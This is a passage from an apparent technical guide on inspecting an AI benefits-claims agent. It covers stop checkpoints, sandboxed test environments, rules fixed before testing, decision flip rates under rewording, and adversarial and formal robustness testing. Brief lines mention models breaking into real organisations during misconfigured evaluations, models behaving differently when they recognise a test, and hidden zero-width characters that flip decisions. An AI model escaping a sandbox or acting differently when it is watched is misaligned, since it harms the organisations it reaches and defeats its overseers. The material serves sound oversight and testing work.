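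Mittelsteadt proposes routing every instruction to a critical part, such as a drone's weapons, through a checkpoint that inspectors could examine while most of the other software stayed secret. The benefits office could put such a checkpoint in front of its payment system. The inspector would read the checkpoint's code and confirm that it rejects instructions after a stop, without examining the model. This works only if the agent has no other route to the money, such as a finance officer's saved password. The checkpoint also can't block payments that passed through it before the stop, so the office would still have to freeze the queue. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the parts of many existing systems are too interconnected to separate easily.

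Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 33 arms control treaties and found that inspectors from permanent organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The researchers also favour continuous monitoring for AI, with visits to follow up anything unusual. This arrangement would suit an agent that its seller can update overnight. A daily comparison of hashes could alert the office to a new system prompt months before an annual inspection.

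### Building a safe test environment

The tests should not delay or alter any real claim. The inspector needs a copy of the office's set-up in which the agent can approve claims and send payment instructions to a simulated payment system. The copy should use invented claimants, or real claims with identifying details removed. The inspector also freezes the records so that the agent finds the same information when it reads each version of a claim.

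The copy has to match the real set-up wherever a difference would affect the result. For example, if the real payment system takes 40 seconds to cancel a payment and the simulated one does it instantly, a stop that takes 30 seconds in the test would take 70 in use. The agent would then meet a 60-second limit in the test but exceed it in use. A model may also behave differently if it recognises the test from obviously invented details, such as a claimant called Test Person.

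Some differences between the simulated system and the real one are worth accepting. The inspector cannot be sure that a stop worked until the daily release of payments has passed, so 60 stops on the real timetable would take 60 working days. If the simulated system releases payments every ten minutes, the 60 stops take about ten hours. The inspector can then repeat a few stops with the daily release, in case the faster timetable hid a fault.

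The test environment itself must restrict what the agent can reach, because an agent may ignore an instruction to leave the live payment system alone. The test copy should hold only passwords that the live system rejects, and the network should block every connection not on a short approved list. Before starting the agent, the inspector runs a simple program inside the environment that tries to reach the live payment system, the office's email server and a public website. Every attempt should fail and appear in the network log. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

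Brundage and colleagues also want test environments to prevent the company from watching or influencing the tests. If the seller saw the test claims early, it could adjust the agent to handle them well, so the inspector should withhold them until the seller has delivered the final version and both sides have recorded its hashes.

### Fixing the rules before seeing the results

*The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes a test for military AI agents in which operators write instructions, including orders to abort, in the words they would really use. Systems that score below a threshold would not get approval. The benefits office should also decide in advance what it will do if the agent fails. For example, it might send all claims from part-time workers to caseworkers until the seller has fixed the agent.

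The stability claim sets a limit of 2%, or 20 changed decisions in 1,000, but a lucky sample can make an agent look more stable than it is. The inspector might therefore set the pass mark at 12 or fewer changed decisions, which an agent with a true flip rate of 2% would achieve less than 5% of the time.

Removing pairs after the test can turn a failure into a pass. Suppose 18 decisions change, and the seller examines those 18 pairs and argues that seven of the rewordings altered the facts. Without those seven, the agent has changed 11 decisions out of 993 and passes. But nobody has checked for the same fault in the 982 pairs whose decisions stayed the same. A caseworker should check all the rewordings before the agent is tested on any of them, and nobody should remove a pair afterwards. The plan also needs a rule for runs that end without a decision. If the agent decides one version of a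 claim and crashes on the other, the inspector should count a change, because one claimant would have received an answer and the other would not.

The stopping rule determines when testing ends. Suppose the inspector checks the results after every 100 pairs and stops as soon as the flip rate is 1.2% (12 in 1,000) or less. An agent that changes 3% of its decisions has about a 19% chance of passing on the first 100 pairs, and each further check gives it another chance. If the inspector instead completes 1,000 pairs before checking, the agent's chance of passing is below 0.1%.

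The inspector should date the plan, have the office and the seller sign it, and record any later change with the reason for it.

### A one-page plan for the claims agent

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Stability claim | On first claims from people in part-time work, rewording the claimant's statement without changing its facts changes fewer than 2% of decisions. |
| Stop claim | When a supervisor presses stop during normal work, the agent halts within 60 seconds. |
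| Test article | Model version, system prompt, tools and permissions, sampling settings, and a copy of the live agent's memory from the day before testing. |
| Proof of identity | Compare hashes of the prompt, tool definitions and settings before and after testing. Run 200 of the live agent's recent claims through the copy. |
| Access | 3,000 runs over eight working days for the stability test, action logs from the agent and the payment system, and control of the test environment. No access to model internals. |
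| Environment | Frozen records, simulated payments and no working connection to live systems. Test the barrier before starting the agent. |
| Stability test | Run 1,000 claims twice as written and once reworded, restoring the memory each time. Compare the first run with the reworded one, and use the second to measure run-to-run variation. |
| Stop test | Press stop 60 times at random moments, with 10 to 50 payments in the queue. Watch the ledger until the next release time has passed. |
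| Exclusions | A caseworker removes and replaces faulty rewordings before testing. Nobody removes a pair afterwards. |
| Missing decisions | If only one version of a claim gets a decision, count a change. If neither does, report the pair separately. |
| Pass marks | Stability: no more than 12 changed decisions, whatever caused them. Stop: all 60 halts within 60 seconds. |
| End of testing | Complete every planned run. Abandon the test only if the agent reaches a live system or the test article changes. |
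| If the agent fails | Stability: send first claims from part-time workers to caseworkers. Stop: suspend the agent's access to the payment system. |
| Outside the plan | Whether decisions are correct, other types of claim, and deliberate deception by the seller. |

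## Measuring how often decisions change under small input changes

The plan for the claims agent sets a pass mark of 12 changed decisions in 1,000 reworded claims. The meaning of that count depends on which claims the inspector samples, which rewordings are harmless, and how often the agent's decision changes when the wording stays the same.

### Sampling claims and counting changes

The stability claim covers first claims from people in part-time work, so the inspector draws a random sample of recent ones. Claims invented for the test are likely to be tidier than real ones, and may leave out the borderline cases where wording has the most effect. Suppose 5% of real claims fall close to a limit in the rules, and rewording changes the agent's decision on 20% of these and 0.5% of the rest. Its flip rate is then 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 1.5%. A sample with no borderline claims would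 put it at 0.5%.

A random sample of 1,000 claims would contain only about 50 borderline ones. To learn more about them, the inspector could test 500 borderline claims and 500 ordinary ones. The agent would change its decision on about 10% of that sample. To estimate the rate in normal use, the inspector has to weight the two groups by their real shares, 5% and 95%, which brings the estimate back to 1.5%.

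The agent then decides both versions of each claim, preferably several times. The inspector restores the agent's memory before every run and randomizes the order of the runs. If the agent decided all the original claims on Monday and all the reworded ones on Tuesday, an overnight update to the model would look like an effect of the wording.

The inspector identifies each decision by what the agent did, such as sending a payment instruction or putting the claim in a caseworker's queue. The agent's letter is weaker evidence, because the agent may write "approved" and never send the payment instruction.

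Running the original and reworded versions of each claim once gives one comparison per claim for the flip rate. The inspector can instead run each version five times, compare every original run with every reworded one, and calculate the share of the 25 comparisons per claim in which the decisions differ.

The direction of the changes matters too. Suppose rewording claimants' statements changes 20 decisions in 1,000, 15 from approval to refusal and five from refusal to approval. The flip rate is 2%, and there are ten fewer approvals overall. If the reworded statements imitate people who are still learning English, the office may worry more about the lost approvals than about the flip rate.

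A change from approval to referral is usually milder than a change to refusal, because a person will review the claim. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a human. But the claimant still waits longer because of how somebody phrased a statement, so the inspector should count the change and list it separately from changes to refusal.

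### Choosing changes that should not matter

Each kind of change in the perturbation class can alter a fact by accident.

| Change | Harmless example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "I work 15 hours a week" becomes "My job is 15 hours weekly." | "About 15 hours" may matter if the limit is 16. |
| Field order | The payslips come before the bank statements. | The order may have shown which of two undated letters came later. |
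| Date format | 3 April 1961 becomes 1961-04-03. | An American reader takes 03/04/1961 to mean 4 March. |
| Typing errors | "Received" becomes "recieved". | One wrong letter turns "I do not work" into "I do now work". |
| Noise | The scan of a payslip is slightly darker. | A 3 starts to look like an 8. |

For a system that reads instruments, the inspector should add noise that matches the instrument's own error, such as errors of up to half a degree for a thermometer accurate to half a degree. When such noise makes a system switch back and forth between two outputs, Larwood and colleagues suggest hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. A display might turn green above 52% and go back to red only below 48%. This works for a display, but it would be unfair in a benefits office, where two people with identical savings could get different decisions because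 of the system's earlier decisions.

The inspector can also change the data the agent looks up. In tests of a simulated airline's customer service, Rabanser and colleagues rewrote a departure time from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM and renamed the fields in the flight database. For the claims agent, the inspector could similarly change the layout of the claimant's record without changing the claim.

Larger changes may reveal weak points sooner. Engineers test some components at high temperatures to make them fail faster, and Pan and colleagues extend this method to AI, where altering queries is one way to apply stress. The inspector could put ten typing errors in each statement instead of one. The resulting flip rate would help the seller find faults, but it would be a poor guide to how often decisions change for claimants who make one mistake.

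Before testing, the caseworker checks the two versions in each pair side by side for any difference in a fact that the rules use, without seeing the agent's decisions. At a minute per pair, checking 1,000 pairs takes about 17 hours. A second caseworker can check some of the pairs independently. If the two often disagree, the inspector needs a narrower perturbation class.

Checking that paraphrases keep the original meaning is more important when the rewording is automatic. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write five paraphrases of each task. They told it to preserve all the information and removed very short results, but they don't describe any check by people. One sample question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital.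 In another sample, with heavier rewording than they used for their main results, "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me", three in total. This version no longer specifies checked bags, so an agent could reasonably book hand luggage instead.

This step requires some view of correctness, because the caseworker doesn't decide the claim but has to know what a correct decision depends on. Suppose the inspector adds "My sister helped me fill in this form." Most benefit rules would ignore that help, but the sentence might suggest that the sister lives with the claimant, which could affect the payment. If the agent refers the claim to a caseworker to find out, it might be unstable or just careful.

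Researchers who study how AI models take risks face the same difficulty. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a gamble and a certain payment, and sometimes added a sentence that they thought should not affect the choice. For example, they added that a financial adviser would review the answer, but a person might reasonably choose more cautiously after reading that. The inspector should report disputable changes separately, so that readers who think such changes should affect the decision can exclude those results.

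### Checking relations between answers

Comparing a system's decisions on a claim and on a changed copy of that claim is a form of *metamorphic testing*, which Chen and colleagues used on their route-finding program. The tester checks a relation that must hold between the outputs for related inputs. The simplest relation is that the decisions are the same.

The tester can check other relations on the claims agent as well. If the benefit covers part of the rent, a higher rent should never reduce the payment when everything else stays the same. Suppose the agent pays £90 a week towards a rent of £150 and £84 towards a rent of £160. At least one payment is wrong, but a count of changed approvals would not include this case because the agent approved both claims. The tester has to check the relation against the benefit rules first. If the rules exclude homes above a certain rent, the relation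 holds only up to that level.

Metamorphic testing can also check whether a decision changes when it should. An agent that refuses every claim has a flip rate of zero, and so can an agent that ignores most of what it reads. The inspector therefore also needs to alter a relevant fact and see whether the decision changes.

An inspector can take 200 claims that the agent approved and raise each claimant's savings to twice the legal limit. The new figure has to appear in every document, including the bank statements, because the agent would have good reason to refer a claim whose documents contradict each other. The agent should no longer approve any of the 200, so if it still approves 14, it has made 14 errors. The inspector doesn't need an answer key, because the new savings rule out approval whether or not the original approval was right.

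The reverse test, lowering the savings on a refused claim, is less conclusive because the agent may have another good reason to refuse it. If an agent never approves anything, the inspector needs a few claims that a caseworker has written to satisfy every condition. The one-page plan has no row for changes that should alter the decision, so the inspector should add one, with its own pass mark, before testing starts.

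### Separating rewording from chance

When the agent approves a claim and then refuses the reworded version, the wording may have had nothing to do with it. Let *p* be the probability that the agent approves the original claim and *q* the probability that it approves the reworded one. For now, suppose that its only other option is to refuse. The two decisions differ if the agent approves the original and refuses the rewording, or does the opposite, so the probability of a difference is

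*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*.

Two runs of the original differ from each other with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs of the rewording with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The average of these is *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*), which measures the run-to-run variation. Subtracting it from the probability above leaves

*p*² + *q*² − 2*pq* = (*p* − *q*)².

Suppose the agent approves a claim 90% of the time as written and 60% of the time after rewording.

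| Comparison | Calculation | Probability of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original with rewording | 0.9 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Original with original | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Rewording with rewording | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Average within versions | (0.18 + 0.48) / 2 | 0.33 |
| Excess | 0.42 − 0.33 | 0.09 |

The excess of 0.09 is easy to misread because it is the square of the change in approval probability. Rewording lowered this claimant's chance of approval by 30 percentage points, or 0.3. Squaring makes small effects look even smaller, so a fall from 90% to 80% produces an excess of only 0.01. The inspector should also report the average change in approval probability. That average can hide effects too, because a rise on one claim cancels a fall on another, whereas squared changes cannot cancel.

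An agent can have a low excess and still be unstable. An agent that approves every claim with probability 0.5, regardless of wording, has an excess of zero and a flip rate of 50%. The plan's pass mark therefore counts all changed decisions, because a claimant who loses money is just as badly off when the cause was chance.

The excess is more useful for deciding what to repair. If most of the disagreement occurs within versions, the seller might reduce the model's randomness or have the agent decide each claim three times and take the majority. Majority voting removes some of the noise but not the effect of the wording. In the example, it would raise the approval probabilities from 0.9 to 0.972 and from 0.6 to 0.648. The flip rate would fall from 42% to 36%, but the excess would rise slightly, from 0.09 to 0.105.

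The plan as written can't measure the excess because it runs each original claim twice but each reworded claim only once. Subtracting only the disagreement between the two original runs would give 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.24, nearly three times the true excess. If the approval probabilities were reversed, with 0.6 for the original and 0.9 for the rewording, the same method would give 0.42 − 0.48 = −0.06. The inspector has to run each rewording twice as well, which raises the total from 3,000 runs to 4,000, or ten working days at 400 runs a day, but doesn't change the pass mark.

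More runs give a better estimate for individual claims. If the agent approves the original in four of five runs and the rewording in two of five, 14 of the 25 comparisons between versions differ, or 56%. Within the original, 4 of the 10 pairs of runs differ, and within the rewording 6 of 10 do, an average of 50%. The estimated excess is therefore 6 percentage points.

Comparing pairs of runs avoids the bias that comes from squaring the difference between the observed shares, which here gives (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16. With only five runs, chance alone pushes the shares apart, so the squared difference is too high on average. For a claim with a true approval probability of 0.5 in both versions, it averages 0.1 when the right answer is zero. Comparing pairs will give negative estimates for some claims, and the inspector should keep those when averaging over the sample. The number of claims and runs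 needed for a firm conclusion has to be calculated separately.

The claims agent can also refer a claim, so it has three possible decisions. If *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the probabilities of decision *k* in the two versions, the excess becomes half the sum of (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)². If rewording moves 30 percentage points from approval to referral and leaves the probability of refusal unchanged, the excess is ½(0.3² + 0² + 0.3²), which is again 0.09.

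All these formulas assume that one run doesn't influence the next, which is another reason to restore the memory before every run.

When evaluators test several rewordings of each claim, they can report either the share of rewordings that change the decision (the flip rate) or the share of claims with at least one such rewording, and they have to specify which. If the agent has a 1% chance of changing its decision on each of ten rewordings, and these chances are independent, the flip rate is 1%, but about 9.6% of claims will have at least one rewording that changes the decision. Neither figure measures the effect of the most damaging wording, which evaluators have to search for deliberately using other methods.

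### What the Princeton scores measure

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University presented their study at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They tested the 15 models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and reason through several steps. The second consists of 26 tasks from τ-bench, the simulated airline, in which the agent handles requests such as cancellations and refunds.

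Their outcome consistency score uses the share of runs in which an agent succeeded at a task. If that share is *p̂*, the task's score is (2*p̂* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs of a task, an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The score falls as runs disagree more often, since (2*p* − 1)² = 1 − 2 × 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's true chance of success and 2*p*(1 − *p*) is the chance that two runs have different outcomes. If an agent has a 90% chance of success, two runs will differ 18% of the time, and its true consistency is 0.64. With few runs, the score overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score zero, but its score from five runs will average 0.2.

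Their robustness scores are the accuracy ratios already described, with a cap of 1. For rewording, the score is

min(accuracy on paraphrases ÷ accuracy on originals, 1).

They use the same ratio when they change data formats and when they make one in five tool calls fail with errors such as timeouts. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

Most models coped well with failed tools and changed formats. Rewording had an uneven effect, which depended partly on the task. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several models lost much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On an open question, the same misreading can send the agent on a different search, and the error grows with each step. If they are right, the claims agent should cope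 better with rewording when it chooses between approving and refusing a claim than when it decides which records to look up.

Princeton University's *Agent* page for o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, lists its scores on three sets of tasks. Accuracy ranged from 34.7% to 72.3%, consistency from 0.69 to 0.73, and robustness from 0.72 to 0.94. These scores predate the final study, and the consistency figures may have changed since, because readers had found a mistake in an earlier draft's calculation of outcome consistency.

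Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. The robustness ratio's independence is unhelpful, because the ratio can miss changes altogether. The claims agent that was right 95% of the time in either date notation would get a perfect score, even though a tenth of its decisions changed when the notation did.

With a less accurate agent, the ratio can miss even more changes. If accuracy on two-way decisions is *a* before rewording and *b* afterwards, the flip rate can be anywhere from the difference between *a* and *b* up to the smaller of *a* + *b* and 2 − *a* − *b*. An agent that is 80% accurate both times gets a perfect score, but its flip rate could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9 and could have changed between 8% and 48% of its decisions. The ratio also misses changes because it is capped at 1. If paraphrases that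 give away part of the answer raise accuracy from 60% to 70%, at least 10% of the results have changed, but the agent still scores 1.

The ratio depends on accuracy more than it should. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, while one that falls from 40% to 32% scores 0.8, even though both lose eight right answers in every hundred.

Outcome consistency isn't fully independent of accuracy either. If an agent's average accuracy is *a*, its true consistency score can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)². An agent that is right 90% of the time must score at least 0.64, while one that is right 60% of the time could score as low as 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent is automatically consistent, but argue that current agents are far enough from perfect for the two properties to differ. This is true, but accuracy limits how low consistency can be well before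 an agent is perfect.

An inspector without an answer key can still use some of their twelve scores.

| Score | What it compares | Does it need an answer key? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Success or failure across runs | Yes, but not for two-way decisions |
| Trajectory consistency (two scores) | Which actions the agent took, and in what order | No |
| Resource consistency | Cost, time and number of calls across runs | Not by its formula, but the accompanying explanation includes only successful runs |
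| Robustness (three scores) | Accuracy with and without a disturbance | Yes |
| Predictability (three scores) | The agent's stated confidence and its success | Yes |
| Safety (two scores) | Rule violations, as judged by another model, and their severity | No, but the judge must know the rules, such as what counts as a correct refund |

Outcome consistency equals (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs in which the agent decides correctly. When only two decisions are possible, testers can calculate it without an answer key, because success rates of 0.8 and 0.2 give the same score. An agent that approves a claim in four runs out of five scores 0.36 whether approval was right or wrong. With three possible decisions, the score depends on the answer key and can mislead. An agent that alternates between refusing and referring a claim it should approve is wrong in every run, so it gets a perfect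 score of 1 even though its decision keeps changing.

The trajectory scores can help explain a changed decision. Suppose the agent reads a claim, searches the record, opens the payslip and approves. In another run, it opens the payslip before searching the record. Both runs use the same actions equally often, so the score for the choice of actions is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in four steps, so the score for their order is 0.5. The models in the study scored much higher for choosing the same actions than for taking them in the same order. A different order is harmless if the decision stays the same, but if the decision changes, an inspector can look for the cause in the order of the actions.

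The study also shows how errors in an answer key can distort results. The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks, and other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, accuracy improved significantly, and the agents' confidence matched their success more closely. Some agents had been marked wrong for correct answers. Comparing decisions directly with each other would have avoided that problem because it doesn't require an answer key, although an ambiguous task could still make decisions vary.

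### Why newer models gave steadier answers

Mikaelson and colleagues studied choices that have no right answer, because how much risk to take is partly a matter of preference. They offered models a choice between a gamble, with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing, and a guaranteed payment of 5 to 15 tokens. The tokens had no value outside the test. The models faced each of the eleven payments 50 times. The researchers used the answers to estimate the payment at which a model would switch from the gamble to the guaranteed sum.

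The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a model that maximizes its average payoff chooses the gamble over a certain payment of 9 tokens and may choose either option when the certain payment is 10. If it chooses the certain payment at 10, its estimated switching point is about 9.5. A more risk-averse model switches to the certain payment at a lower amount.

The researchers measured how much the switching point varied between runs of the same prompt, and how far it moved when they changed details that should not matter. They call both measures "stability", but a higher number means a less stable model.

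The researchers tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in three sizes. Variation between runs and sensitivity to changes in the prompt both generally fell from one generation to the next, and within each generation the larger models were steadier. But variation between runs did not fall from the mid-sized GPT-5.4 to its GPT-5.6 successor, and the two smaller GPT-5.4 models broke the downward trend in prompt sensitivity. The researchers could not explain why.

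A longer test covered four current models, with 37 changes to the wording or layout and 31 extra sentences. The figures below are in tokens.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (variation between runs) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Wording or layout | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| An extra sentence | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
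| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payments shown together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

Opus 5 was less stable than the others according to Mikaelson and colleagues' figures, although they write that it was more stable. Showing the payments together instead of separately moved its switching point by almost 1.5 tokens, on a gamble worth 10.

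Each figure except the variation between runs is the largest difference between any two versions of the prompt. The largest of many differences tends to be bigger than the largest of a few, so the figures for 37 layouts and for two orders aren't directly comparable. For the wording and the extra sentences, the researchers also left out the least steady fifth of the results. An inspector who did the same when testing the claims agent would remove the cases that matter most.

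The newer OpenAI models were also less cautious. The switching point of the full-sized models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the newer models just calculate the gamble's average value and choose the larger number. That calculation gives the same result however the question is worded. In support of this, older models came closer to the average value when they saw all the payments together or had to explain their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

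Other scenarios suggest that any clear rule can have this effect. When a bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, rewording moved the models' switching points by only 0.01 to 0.06, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of possible switching points. The models were consistently cautious in those cases. When the scenario left it unclear whether caution was appropriate, their switching points moved by 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers call this explanation tentative, and it rests on a handful of scenarios. If it also holds for the claims agent, its decisions should be steadier on a fixed savings limit than on whether someone had a good reason for claiming late. The inspector's sample should include both kinds of claim.

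A model that is stable in one setting may not be stable in another. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly reacted to changes of wording in the token game. When the gamble was in dollars, it was indifferent to risk at an average value of $10, but at $10 million it accepted about 8% less than the average in exchange for certainty. More caution with larger sums may be sensible, but it means that a test on small sums doesn't predict how a model will treat large ones. Similarly, a test of the claims agent on weekly payments of £90 is weak evidence of how it would handle a £9,000 payment of arrears.

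A model's decisions can also be stable because it ignores the circumstances. The researchers compared older and newer models from seven families, using two other AI models to classify the explanations from each family. When GPT-4o chose the option with the higher average value, 35% of its replies never discussed the situation described in the prompt, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6. An agent that disregarded a claimant's circumstances would decide consistently when claims were reworded, so the inspector would discover the fault only by changing a relevant fact.

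Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. In one scenario, the model had to choose how much freedom from human review to accept. It refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the certain option did. If *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.89, reversing the options would change whether the model answers about 88% of the time, and run-to-run variation would account for only 11 percentage points of that. The plan counts a change whenever only one version of a claim gets a decision, because an inspector who discarded the unanswered questions would have missed this effect.

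## Searching for the worst case, and proving a bound

The claims agent could pass its stability test with only eight changed decisions in 1,000 and still have a serious weakness. The inspector picks the rewordings without knowing their effect, so the test may miss a rare but damaging one. If one harmless rewording in 100,000 turns a refusal into an approval, a test of 1,000 random rewordings has a 99% chance of missing every such case.

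Rare changes matter most when somebody can gain from finding them. A claimant who discovers a phrase that gets claims approved could post it online, and 200 people might use it the next day. Rare changes also matter when a system handles many cases. If a wording appears by accident in one of every 100,000 claims, an agent that handles 400 claims a day would see it about once a year, but a national system that decides 50 million claims a year would see it about 500 times.

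### Local robustness and the boundary

A decision rule *f* is *locally robust* at an input *x* if it gives the same decision for every input within a distance ε of *x*:

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) whenever the distance from *x* to *x*′ is at most ε.

ISO/IEC (2023), a joint standard from two international standards bodies, includes the example of a photograph of a car that a system should still classify as a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. A single exception breaks this condition, though it would barely change an average flip rate. Proving that the condition holds for one photograph doesn't prove that it holds for any other.

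No useful system can be locally robust everywhere if its inputs vary continuously. The display that turns green above 50% is red at 0% and green at 100%. A tester who checks the midpoint, 50%, finds red, so the colour must change between 50% and 100%. The next midpoint, 75%, is green, so the change lies between 50% and 75%. After 20 such steps, the tester has two readings less than 0.0001 percentage points apart with different colours, and can keep halving the gap forever.

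The same holds for any rule that gives at least two different decisions, as long as the inputs form a connected space, meaning one that cannot be divided into two separate open regions. If every input had some surrounding region in which the decision stayed the same, the approved inputs would form one open region and the rest would form another. That is impossible in a connected space, so only a constant rule, such as refusing every claim, can keep its decision the same around every input.

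A similar argument applies to text, even though text is not continuous. Changing one character at a time can turn an approved claim into a refused one, so at some point a single character must change the decision. That change in decision may be justified, for example if the character is a digit in the claimant's savings.

Since boundaries are unavoidable, an inspector should ask how many real cases lie near one. If the display's readings are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, 1% of them fall within half a point of the threshold. If they follow a normal distribution around 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 20% do. The benefits office could count the claimants whose savings are within £50 of the limit.

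In *Can We Rely on AI?*, Higham (2023) argues that legal goals such as robustness are, in a well-defined sense, mathematically unachievable, and that laws therefore need to define their terms in detail. An inspector can reasonably demand that no change within a stated distance alters the decision in more than a stated share of real cases, but not that small changes never alter a decision.

### Why random changes miss the boundary

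A reading on a display can only go up or down, but a small colour image contains thousands of numbers that can each change. A random change is spread across all of them, so very little of it moves the image towards the boundary where the classifier's decision changes. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary, can tolerate random noise √*d* times as large as the smallest change that can alter its decision, where *d* is the number of input values. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, *d* is 3,072 and the factor is about 55.

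Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how often random testing would succeed. Suppose the boundary is flat near an input and its nearest point is at distance ε. If a tester chooses changes at random from all those up to size δ, the probability that any one of them crosses the boundary is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(*d*/2).

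For the small image, with changes up to twice as large as necessary, this is less than 10⁻¹⁹².

They then trained networks to tell pairs of classes apart in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For a typical pair, such as aeroplanes and cats, they could find a damaging change for about 90% of the test images. When they tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images, up to twice the size of the damaging one, only 0.17% of the images changed class. With random changes up to ten times the size, about 41% did. Under the formula, each random change of that size would have at most a one in ten million chance of changing the class. The formula therefore exaggerates the difficulty for real networks, whose boundaries aren't flat. But a tester who used only modest random changes would have found almost nothing wrong.

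Random testing may work better on language models. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) found that random typing errors and format changes often did substantial damage. They attribute this to the models' internal features, which varied mainly in four or five directions on each task. With *d* = 5 and changes up to twice the necessary size, the formula's limit is 24%. This is some reassurance about the random rewordings in the claims agent's test, although their main experiments used simple classification tasks.

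### Searching for a damaging change

In an adversarial search, the tester looks for a change to the input that alters the decision, and uses each result to choose what to try next. A tester who can see inside an image classifier can calculate how much each pixel affects the score and then adjust all the pixels slightly in the most damaging direction. Higham did this to a photograph of a golden retriever. The new image looked the same to a person, but the network classified it as a cabbage butterfly.

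A tester who can only send queries can estimate the same direction by changing one value at a time. This takes 3,073 queries per step for 3,072 values. For the claims agent, the inspector would change words instead. If the seller reveals the probability of each decision, the inspector can keep the rewordings that make approval more likely and vary them further. With only the decisions, the inspector learns little until a rewording changes one.

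The search should include changes a caseworker cannot see. Zhou and colleagues inserted zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen but are still in the text the model receives. A claimant could paste them into a statement.

Run-to-run variation can produce false discoveries. If the agent has a 0.5% chance of changing its decision each time it sees the same claim again, 150 attempts will produce at least one change 53% of the time, even if wording has no effect. The inspector should therefore rerun any rewording that seemed to change the decision, perhaps 20 times, and compare the results with 20 new runs of the original. A caseworker then checks that the rewording kept the facts, because a search for rewordings that change the decision can easily turn up ones that change the claim's meaning.

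If the search finds a change to a claim that is within the stated perturbation class and is confirmed to alter the agent's decision, the agent is not locally robust at that claim. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the agent is robust, because a better search might find such a change. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) cites several published defences that withstood the attacks known at the time but were later broken by stronger ones. The inspector should report how many claims the search covered and how many attempts it made on each, and should exclude the changes it finds from the flip rate.

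### Verifying the network

Formal verification treats a neural network as a mathematical formula and tries to prove that no input within the chosen distance changes the decision. ISO/IEC lists three possible outcomes: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

Exact methods use mathematical solvers to establish whether a counterexample exists. Conservative methods are faster but sometimes fail to certify a decision that is stable. Many calculate the range of values each layer of the network could produce. Suppose a network copies an input *x* into two internal values, *u* and *v*, and approves a claim when *u* − *v* is above −0.1. The difference is always zero, so the network always approves. But if *x* can lie anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, a method that tracks the two ranges separately must allow for *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 1.1, a difference of −0.2, so it can't rule out a refusal.

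Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values a network calculates. Later methods may handle larger networks, but ISO/IEC still described scale as a possible problem in 2023.

Verifying the claims agent would require all of the model's numerical parameters, which its supplier is unlikely to hand over. Even with them, a proof about the model would not cover the record search or the payment system. The method would suit a small network that scores a claim's fraud risk from a dozen numbers.

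### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee without any examination of the network's internals. It builds a new classifier around the original one, in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier on every copy. The most common decision becomes the smoothed classifier's decision.
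3. From the counts, calculate a lower bound *p* on the probability that a noisy copy gets that decision.
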